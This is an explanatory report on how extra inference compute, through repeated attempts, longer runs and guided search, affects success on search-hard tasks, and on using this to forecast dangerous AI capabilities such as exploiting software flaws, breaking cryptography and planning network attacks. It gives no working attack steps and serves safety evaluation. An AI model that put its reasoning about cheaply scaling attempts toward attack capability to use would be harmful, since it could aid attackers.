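# Does more inference compute solve search-hard problems? Evidence from proofs, planning and cyber attack, and what it means for forecasting dangerous capabilities

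## Search problems, inference compute and two ways to forecast

A search-hard problem is a task with a very large number of candidate answers, where checking a candidate takes much less work than finding a correct one. A combination lock is an everyday example. Four dials of ten digits give 10,000 settings, and a thief who knows nothing about the right one will try about 5,000 on average before the lock opens. Each try takes perhaps a second and shows clearly whether the setting is right. Every extra dial multiplies the number of settings by ten, but checking one takes no longer. With ten dials, the thief can expect to need more than 150 years.

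Large language models have made it cheap to attempt many tasks that used to require a skilled person. Whoever runs a model can pay for more attempts at a problem, or longer ones, without training anything new. How much this extra spending helps with search-hard problems matters for safety, because several of the capabilities that worry governments, such as breaking into computer systems, involve this kind of search.

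### Easy to check, slow to find

Mathematical proof is the cleanest technical example, because a program can check the result. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof works in Lean. At each step, the prover receives a state, which consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain. It proposes a tactic, a short command that changes the state. In a proof that there is no largest prime, for example, a good tactic is to define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean runs the command and returns the new state. Once no goals remain, a component of Lean called the kernel verifies the argument from axioms to conclusion.

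The kernel does this mechanically, but the prover needs a good deal of insight, because nothing in the statement about primes points to n! + 1 and a tactic can be almost any line of text. If only 100 tactics looked plausible at each step, a twenty-step proof would be one of 10<sup>40</sup> possible sequences.

The verifier is whatever determines if a candidate is correct. For the lock it is the shackle, and for a Lean proof it is Lean's kernel. For other problems it may be a software test, a program crash, a laboratory experiment or another model.

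Being able to check an answer quickly does not guarantee that anyone will find one. The most famous example of this gap is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but as of late November 2026 nobody had published a proof. That month a design-tool company publicly set AI agents to work on the problem and counted only claims that passed Lean. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that after about twenty hours the count stood at 5,369 agent sessions, 457 checked lemmas (small intermediate results) and five refuted claims. Maier saw no sign in those numbers that an answer was any closer. Lean can certify that a lemma is true, but not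 that it will help settle the problem.

Many tasks are hard for other reasons. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. A new diet takes a minute to invent but years to test, because physical work limits how fast the test can go. Wei thinks the speed of iteration explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

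Other tasks depend on knowledge. Someone who has never learned the safe dose of a drug can't deduce it by thinking for longer, and would have no way to tell if a guess was right. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that evaluators grade against doctors' criteria, is an example. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tried on HealthBench stopped improving within the amount of computing that evaluators normally allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* contrasts this with running code or testing an exploit, where a system can check its own work and extra computing helps most.

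Whether a problem is search-hard depends partly on the task and partly on which verifier people have built for it. Reading a stranger's code to see if it is right is tedious, but as Wei points out, once somebody has written thorough tests, they can check any number of candidate programs in seconds.

### Attempts, budgets and scaffolds

Language models read and write tokens, which are word fragments. Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and the developer pays for it before anyone uses the model. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation used to run the trained model on a task, and whoever runs the model can choose how much to use. Ord (2025) observes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a user can apply 1,000 times more inference compute to a hard mathematics problem than to an easy one, whereas scaling up pre-training tenfold raises the cost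 of every query.

An attempt, which many papers call a trajectory or a rollout, is one independent run of a model at a task, from start to stop. The token budget is the most text that the model may read and write in one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, counts input, output and the model's private reasoning against the budget. It allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on its five main benchmarks. Few answers are nearly that long, but a model working in steps rereads its transcript at each step, and the rereading counts towards the budget.

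The scaffold is the software that manages all this. It gives the model tools and memory, and it sets the rules for continuing or stopping. The scaffold in the AISI study let models run code on the tasks that required it. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, it replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote. It also ended an attempt after the model submitted equivalent answers three times in a row. Such details affect how much a large budget can help.

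Extra compute can go into more independent attempts (parallel scaling) or into one longer attempt (serial scaling). With more attempts, coverage is usually the measure that matters. It is the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves. In a longer attempt, the model can detect a mistake and return to an earlier step.

Using a lot of compute at inference became routine only with reasoning models. Before them, a ChatGPT query cost less than a cent, according to *RL for LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition exam, rose smoothly with more training and with more time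 to think. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with one sample per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. According to Brown's slides, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, OpenAI's gold-medal system for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and current scaffolds for days or weeks. The gains from inference compute depend on the task and on the method of search or verification, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

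### Dangerous capabilities with a search at their core

AISI tests frontier models in domains that include cyber attack, chemistry and biology, and autonomy skills such as simplified versions of a model copying itself to other computers. Four capabilities in or near these domains center on a search-hard problem, but each also requires work other than search.

**Finding and exploiting software flaws.** To find a flaw, an attacker searches a program's possible inputs for one that crashes it or gives the attacker control. Running each candidate and seeing what happens is a fast, simple test. Turning a flaw into a working exploit is a similar search. But an attacker also has to choose a target, get a foothold, avoid detection by defenders, and use what they steal. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the institute's short cyber tasks cover only some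 of the skills a real attack needs, and that its simulated networks are small and undefended, with the attacker already inside.

**Breaking cryptography.** Encryption is designed to be a hard search problem. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, far too many to guess one by one. Researchers instead search for mathematical weaknesses that shrink the space, and they can often test a proposed weakness on a scaled-down version of the cipher. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so it is unclear how much computing the discoveries took. They also said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Turning a mathematical result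 into a usable attack can take much more work. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that even a proof of P = NP would leave almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". An attacker would still need a fast enough algorithm and access to the encrypted traffic.

**Parts of biological design.** A protein of 100 amino acids has around 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences, and a designer wants one of the few that have a particular function. Whether this counts as search-hard depends on the verifier. A computer model that predicts a protein's behaviour can screen candidates quickly but makes errors. A laboratory experiment is more accurate but slower. Inference compute cannot replace the physical work of obtaining materials and producing, storing and handling an agent, which requires practical skill.

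**Planning long operations.** The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a simulator, a plan can be checked by running it. AISI has built two such simulators, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Outside a simulator, checking a plan may mean carrying it out, and a failed step, unlike a wrong guess on a combination lock, can alert the target and close the route permanently.

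### Two ways to date a capability

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI systems will be able to do one part of this, such as exploiting a certain class of flaw with a 30% chance of success per attempt.

One way to forecast is to extend a benchmark trend. The forecaster plots the best score of successive models against release date, usually at one fixed budget, and continues the line. Some trends replace the score with the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI's cyber trend does this, allowing every model 2.5 million tokens per task and fitting an exponential curve to the leading models' results. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. It keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time, and because recent models succeed so often without it that no tasks are long enough to measure their limit.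 Some fixed budget is necessary in any case. *CT0* (2026), a cybersecurity paper, says that a score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, measures the budget as much as the model if nobody states the budget. But a trend at a fixed budget describes progress only at that budget.

The alternative keeps the model fixed and varies the budget. A compute-per-attempt curve plots a model's success rate against the compute allowed for one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs from two numbers for each attempt *i*: its final score s<sub>i</sub>, which on a pass-or-fail task is 1 or 0, and the token count κ<sub>i</sub> at which it first reached that score. For N attempts, the height of the curve at budget t is

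S(t) = (1/N) Σ s<sub>i</sub> · 1[κ<sub>i</sub> ≤ t]

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the attempt got there within t tokens and 0 if it did not. On pass-or-fail tasks S(t) is simply the share of attempts that had succeeded by then. One batch of long runs therefore gives the curve for every smaller budget too.

These charts nearly always have a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on such a chart, which looks like steady progress, means that the compute needed for each further percentage point rises exponentially. The line must eventually flatten because scores cannot exceed 100%. Often it flattens sooner, into a plateau where more compute adds little or nothing within the range tested.

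To get a date from the curve, the forecaster asks who will be able to afford the budget at which success becomes likely, and when. Brown argues for evaluating models this way in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. The reason he gives in his slides is that safety evaluations typically cost under $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. Attackers may not need to spend that much very often, because, as Ord notes, some kinds of misuse require high performance on only a handful of tasks.

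Prices also fall. Brown suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, which would be a faster fall than the typical measured rate. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, with wide variation between score levels. At that rate, $1 million becomes about $14,000 after one year and under $200 after two. At either rate, a small group will fairly soon be able to afford what only a state can afford now.

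The two methods can give quite different dates for the same capability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* offers a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Add an equally hypothetical trend in which success at the smaller budget doubles every six months:

- **Trend at 2 million tokens:** 5% today, 10% in six months, 20% in twelve, 30% in between fifteen and sixteen.
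- **Curve for today's model:** 5% at 2 million tokens, 30% at 50 million, both today.

A forecaster using the first line would tell a government that it has more than a year before the capability arrives, while one using the second would say it is already available to anyone willing to buy 25 times as many tokens. That may not be much of a barrier, because runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average in AISI's tests.

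If the curve had instead flattened at 12%, no budget would get today's model to 30%, and only the trend line would give a date. Ord reports that current techniques often plateau like this. Which forecast to trust more for tasks useful to an attacker depends on the shape of the curves for real proofs, plans and exploits, and on how quickly new generations of models raise them.

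## What repeated attempts buy

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to run a model on the same task again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. Suppose also that the verifier never errs (real ones do, which lowers the return on extra attempts). One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

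1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

This is coverage for a single task. Papers often write it as pass@k, so pass@1 is the success rate of one attempt.

If each attempt at a hard task has a success probability of p = 0.001, an even chance of success takes about 693 attempts, since 0.999<sup>693</sup> ≈ 0.5. The chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts, 86% after 2,000 and 95% after 3,000. The returns shrink even though each attempt is equally likely to succeed, because a later attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed. While success is still unlikely, doubling the attempts almost doubles the chance.

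A thief trying to open a four-dial combination lock never needs to repeat a setting, so he is certain to open it within 10,000 tries. A model guessing settings independently would repeat some, so it would have only a 63% chance of opening the lock after 10,000 guesses.

### From one task to a benchmark

A benchmark averages over tasks with very different values of p. Three tasks are enough to show what the averaging does.

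| Attempts | Task with p = 0.5 | Task with p = 0.01 | Task with p = 0 | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| 100 | about 100% | 63% | 0% | 54% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 0% | 67% |

Mean coverage never passes 67%, because no number of attempts solves the third task. A forecaster could not infer this ceiling from the first three rows. Up to 100 attempts, each tenfold increase adds 18 to 20 percentage points, which looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Extending that line would give a forecast of about 73% at 1,000 attempts and 92% at 10,000.

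The average climbs steadily because the chance of solving each task rises at a different point. After ten attempts, the easy task's chance has almost stopped rising and the harder one's is just starting to. With hundreds of tasks whose p values span several orders of magnitude, the average can climb smoothly over a wide range of attempts. The chance of solving any single task rises over a much narrower range. When p is small, going from a 5% to a 95% chance takes only about sixty times as many attempts.

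Using the benchmark average in the formula also gives the wrong result. The mean p of the three tasks is 0.17, which would imply 84% coverage after ten attempts, but the true figure is 36%. Predicting success on a particular task, such as exploiting a specific flaw, requires an estimate of p for that task.

### Ten thousand tries

Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage over an unusually wide range. Their models are now old, but much of the later work on coverage starts from their data. They used five kinds of task: two sets of mathematics word problems (GSM8K and MATH), proofs in Lean, programming-competition problems from CodeContests, and repairs to real software from SWE-bench Lite. On the first four, they ran two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model 10,000 times per problem. The software repairs needed a scaffold and many steps per attempt,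 so they stopped at 250 attempts.

Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Some very small models gained the most. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The researchers checked answers to the word problems against a key, so those figures are upper limits for a user without one.

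More attempts did not help in one case. Eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

They also found that, for most models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage c roughly followed a power of the number of attempts k, log c ≈ αk<sup>β</sup>, with α and β fitted to the data. The fit was poor for some curves, especially those for the Lean proofs. Within a model family, the curves had similar slopes on a logarithmic chart and differed mainly in horizontal position. To match a better model in the family, a weaker one needed roughly a fixed multiple of the better model's attempts.

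### Why the average follows a power law

On each task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k, but the average of that chance over a benchmark often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed both patterns on the same 128 MATH problems and traced the difference to how p varies across tasks.

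The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, shows how this works. If p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, its density is proportional to p<sup>a−1</sup>(1 − p)<sup>b−1</sup>. The average failure rate after k attempts is the mean of (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>:

E[(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>] = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) ≈ C · k<sup>−a</sup> for large k

Here B is the beta function and C is a constant that depends on a and b. The exponent depends only on a, which determines how concentrated tasks are near p = 0. After k attempts, most tasks with p well above 1/k have been solved, but few with p well below it have. The share of tasks with p below 1/k is proportional to k<sup>−a</sup>, so the failure rate is too. The parameter b mostly describes the easier tasks and affects only the constant.

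If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 (a = b = 1), average failure is exactly 1/(k + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many attempts. Progress is much slower when a is smaller. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted a Beta model to Brown and colleagues' curves and found a typical exponent of about 0.35. (Levi applies the distribution to the chance of failure, so his β is the a used here.) At 0.35, each halving of the remaining failures takes about seven times as many attempts.

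Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, average failure follows a power law with exponent a if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p<sup>a−1</sup>. Without such a tail, the average falls faster. They saw this for one model on a set of jailbreak prompts, all of which worked within the budget.

This leads to a way to forecast coverage with less compute. The usual method computes coverage at many values of k and fits a line through the logarithms. Schaeffer and colleagues instead count the successes on each task, fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates, and calculate coverage at any k from that distribution. With n attempts per task, they can't tell apart success rates below about 1/n, so they require only that the fitted distribution put the right total share of tasks in that range. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method cut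 the relative error about tenfold, or matched the usual method's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. On real data with large samples, the two methods broadly agreed.

The saving comes from assuming a shape for the part of the distribution the data don't cover. A smooth Beta-like distribution has no group of tasks with a success probability of exactly zero, so it predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100%. Levi adds a factor for maximum coverage, which allows for a lower ceiling, but an evaluator can estimate that factor only after the coverage curve has begun to level off.

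### Where the formula misleads

**Attempts that repeat the same mistake.** When a model samples its answers at random from a fixed prompt, the attempts are statistically independent. If the model nearly always makes the same mistake, p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, is very low. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, studied 22 mathematics problems that a model called ProRL-1.5B never solved in 256 attempts, although the model it was trained from had solved each at least once. On these problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 88% of the responses. After 4,352 attempts per problem, 13 of the 22 were still unsolved. When Yang gave the model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution for nine of the problems, it succeeded only 17% of the time.

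Attempts can also share a fault unrelated to the model, such as a broken tool in the scaffold that makes all 1,000 fail. Levi models such dependence by replacing k with a smaller effective number of attempts, the sum of i<sup>−κ</sup> for i from 1 to k, where κ sets how quickly the value of each new attempt falls. With κ = 0.5, 100 attempts are worth about 19 independent ones. This version also fitted Brown and colleagues' curves well at large k, even though it gives every task the same p. We therefore can't tell from a slowly rising curve alone whether some tasks are very hard or the attempts are too alike. Very hard tasks call for more attempts, but if the attempts are too alike, they need to be more varied.

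**Tasks with no chance of success.** A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so p is rarely exactly zero. But a task with p = 10<sup>−12</sup> would need hundreds of billions of attempts, so p is effectively zero for any real budget. The claim that weak models never find some software bugs is a claim that p is effectively zero for those bugs. Pythia's 10,000 failures per problem on CodeContests are consistent with p being effectively zero for those problems, but can't prove it.

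A small number of failed attempts can't show whether many more would succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a task and all fail. At the usual 95% confidence, the chance of success per attempt, p, could still be anything up to about 0.03. If p is 0.03, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a success, but if p is 0.00001, they will almost certainly all fail. Yang gives a similar example of two problems with p of 0.001 and 0.00001. Each would probably show no success in 256 attempts, but over 4,096 attempts the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the second has a 4% chance.

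Within the range of the data there is a good estimator. Given N attempts of which C succeeded, evaluators calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains at least one success:

1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

With one success in 100 attempts, this estimator gives coverage of exactly 10% at ten attempts. It is unbiased, but it can't estimate coverage for more attempts than were sampled (k > N).

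Yang tested predictions beyond that point by fitting a flexible distribution to 256 attempts per problem and predicting the gap in coverage between trained and untrained models at up to 4,096 attempts. The observed gaps all fell inside the 90% intervals, but at 4,096 attempts those intervals were about six points wide, roughly ten times the size of the gaps. For two of the five trained models, the best guess of the gap had the wrong sign. Schaeffer and colleagues' method may estimate the general slope of a curve from relatively few attempts, but it does little to guard against an unexpected ceiling.

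### Does reinforcement learning add solvable tasks?

The parallel curves within a model family suggest that a better model does in one attempt what an older one did in a hundred. If progress consisted only of this, running today's model many times would show which tasks its successors will do reliably. Since April 2025, researchers have argued over whether this is true of progress from reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models.

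In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each training problem, often 8 or 16. A verifier marks each one right or wrong, and an update to the model then makes the correct ones more likely. The base model is the model before this training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256. On one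 competition exam, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but adds no new problems to that set and removes some.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern, although a base model with hundreds of tries may reach the right final answer that way. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had answered, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24. They also saw the same crossing curves in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a reply from June 2025, proposes excluding lucky guesses by counting an attempt only if both its reasoning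 and its answer are correct.

More seriously, Yang argued that many of the published crossings may be noise. Estimates at different numbers of attempts, such as 50 and 51, come from the same runs, so separate error bars at each point can't establish that two curves cross. Yang required a 95% confidence band around the whole difference between the curves to lie above zero at some small number of attempts and below zero at some larger one. Of nine public models tested at their usual token limits, one narrowly passed, and it failed once Yang corrected for the number of comparisons. Four of the nine came from Yue and colleagues' evidence. The curves for all four visibly crossed, but three failed the test even without that correction. The losses may still be real. Yang calculated that, with 1,000 problems, the test for a loss would detect a deficit of about one point only about a fifth of the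 time.

The token limit strongly affected the results. Base models tend to ramble, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers. With 8,000 tokens per response, the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit 31% of the time, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR itself, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed but failed the test, and at 32,000 they passed it.

Yang then ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and 32,000 tokens per response. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR and ProRL, led their base model by 8 and 11 points at one attempt but trailed it by 2 points at 128. The data did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters.

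The two-point deficits are net of gains and losses. Each of the smaller models lost 33 problems that the base solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. Yang's totals imply that DeepScaleR also gained 12 problems the base had missed, and ProRL 11, so both would have finished ahead of the base without the losses. A user who pooled attempts from the base and trained models would cover all the lost and gained problems. Most other hard problems became easier, so training did not lower success rates on hard problems as a whole.

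In a controlled experiment, Yang trained one small model in several ways and measured each version's coverage on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each problem. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems. Only one of the four crossings passed the strict test. A fifth version, trained on written solutions, stayed ahead of the base model throughout and led it by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts.

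*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such losses. In Liu's model, training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies. Suppose strategy A always solves 70% of problems, strategy B always solves the other 30%, and a model picks each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, and after ten attempts it solves nearly every problem. If training makes it pick A 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66%, but coverage after ten attempts drops to 90%. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of solving some problems. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model given enough attempts. When one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without reducing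 success on any problem.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but this follows largely from Liu's assumptions. The analysis fixes each strategy's chance of solving each problem, so training can change only how often the model picks each strategy. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training can create or improve strategies.

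### How training reaches new tasks

The usual algorithm scores each attempt against the average of its group, so when all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the update is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems just beyond its ability.

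Reinforcement learning also keeps training the model on problems it can already solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that a problem the model has a 1 in 8 chance of solving per attempt is almost certain to be solved within 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. On two hard mathematics benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

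Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. When they trained only on problems with no success so far and penalised the failed attempts directly, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. The full method they built on this idea mostly prevented losses. Its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three of four benchmarks and ten points higher on the fourth, the 2025 AIME exam, a difference of three problems out of 30.

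The clearest case of a new ability comes from an artificial setting. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in training. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters had no success in 128 attempts, and ordinary pass-or-fail training didn't help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which raised the model's success rate slightly above zero, and switched back to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more steps the model solved under 1% of the puzzles, then abruptly learned to solve nearly all of them. It reached 100% on 100 test puzzles from the same family as the training puzzles. In a separate test of transfer, trained models still did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

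*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found a more modest kind of novelty in a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models solved larger puzzles and found solutions with shapes absent from training, apparently by recombining steps they knew. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned to reason in only one direction, forward or backward, improved at first, then stalled at about 60% and 50% respectively on harder problems. A model that had seen both directions did better because training could select between them.

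Longer training has had mixed results. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies the base model cannot reach even with extensive sampling. But their model fell behind its base in Yang's clean comparison, so any new strategies brought no net gain at 128 attempts on competition mathematics. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains faded and performance sometimes got worse.

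Outside help has worked more consistently. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole coverage curve. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave the model worked solutions to just 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, compared with a 0.5-point drop under ordinary reinforcement learning.

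So pass-or-fail training on mathematics mostly makes models more reliable, with little net change in coverage. In a typical example from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model newly got 29 GSM8K problems right after training, but the base model had solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. This pattern doesn't hold when training supplies partial credit or someone else's solutions. Sun and colleagues note that partial credit is easy to give in programming, where a program can pass some of its tests, and harder in mathematics, where someone must grade the intermediate steps. Repeated attempts by today's model may therefore predict its successors' abilities less well in code, and perhaps in cyber attack, than in mathematics. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies measured how training changes coverage in the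 leading laboratories' largest models.

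## What longer attempts and guided search buy

Independent attempts share no results, so if a model fails nine-tenths of the way through a proof, the next attempt starts again from the first line. Compute can instead go into one longer attempt that keeps its partial results. A model looking for an input that crashes a program can record what it has ruled out, run a new input, read the error message and revise its guess. If an approach fails, the model can return to the last point that worked.

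Two short calculations show how much this can matter, one for choosing the right step from many options and one for carrying out steps reliably.

### Guidance and the depth of a search

Suppose a solution is a sequence of d steps with b options at each step, and nothing indicates which options are better. There are b<sup>d</sup> possible sequences. A searcher with enough compute to try C of them can cover every sequence up to a depth of

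d = log C / log b

With b options per step, ten times as much compute lets a search go log 10 / log b steps deeper, which is one step if b = 10 and about 3.3 if b = 2. Reducing the number of options helps much more. A trillion tries reach a depth of 6 steps with 100 options per step, 12 with ten and about 40 with two.

In a twenty-step Lean proof with 100 plausible tactics at each step, there are 10<sup>40</sup> possible sequences. A guide that narrowed each choice to three tactics would leave about 3.5 billion, which a computer could work through. But if only one sequence works, the guide has to keep the right tactic at all twenty steps. A guide that keeps it 99% of the time at each step will keep the whole proof 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%, and in the remaining cases no amount of compute spent on the narrowed search will find the proof.

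A language model is already a guide of this kind, because it proposes a few likely steps out of a vast number. Tree search adds a way of judging unfinished work. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish it from sampling complete answers and choosing among them at the end. Tree search moves compute between partial solutions before any of them is complete. A simple version goes like this:

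1. Start a list of unfinished states that contains only the original problem.
2. Take the state with the best score and have the model propose a few next steps.
3. Score the new states, add the good ones to the list and drop the rest.
4. Go back to step 2 until a complete solution passes the verifier or the compute runs out.

This search backtracks without a separate instruction, because when the scores on one branch fall, the best state left on the list may be several steps back. The scores can come from a program or a trained model, which may rank the branches incorrectly.

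Evolutionary search works with complete answers, and suits problems where one answer can be measurably better than another, such as making a program run faster:

1. Have the model write a population of answers, and score them.
2. Select some of them, favoring the best.
3. Have the model modify or combine the selected answers.
4. Score the new answers, replace the weakest in the population and go back to step 2.

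Recursive self-aggregation is a similar method that uses no scores. The model writes each new answer after reading a few earlier ones chosen at random, so it has to pick out the good parts itself. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) ran it with 12 answers at a time in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*.

### Fifty steps in a row

Now suppose the model knows what to do at each step but sometimes does it wrong. Say a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%, so one success takes about 194 attempts on average. At 95% per step, the chance is 7.7%, and the average falls to about 13 attempts. Halving the error rate per step therefore cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 15.

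If the model can check each step and retry it when it is wrong, a step takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 tries on average. The whole task then takes about 56 steps, including retries, compared with about 9,700 steps for 194 full attempts. The gap widens as tasks get longer. A 100-step task takes about 111 steps with checking, but more than 37,000 full attempts on average without it.

The figure of 56 assumes that the check catches every error. If it misses one error in ten, the finished task is right only about 58% of the time. The figure also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first try and that the model can undo a bad step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measured how success falls in nine models as the number of steps grows, found the steepest fall in a cipher task where one early mistake spoils everything after it. The largest models showed the same pattern.

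### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure them in skilled human time instead. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has tested many models on software and research tasks of known human length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits those results well. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, whether it is near the beginning of the task or the end. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

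S(t) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

where h is the half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

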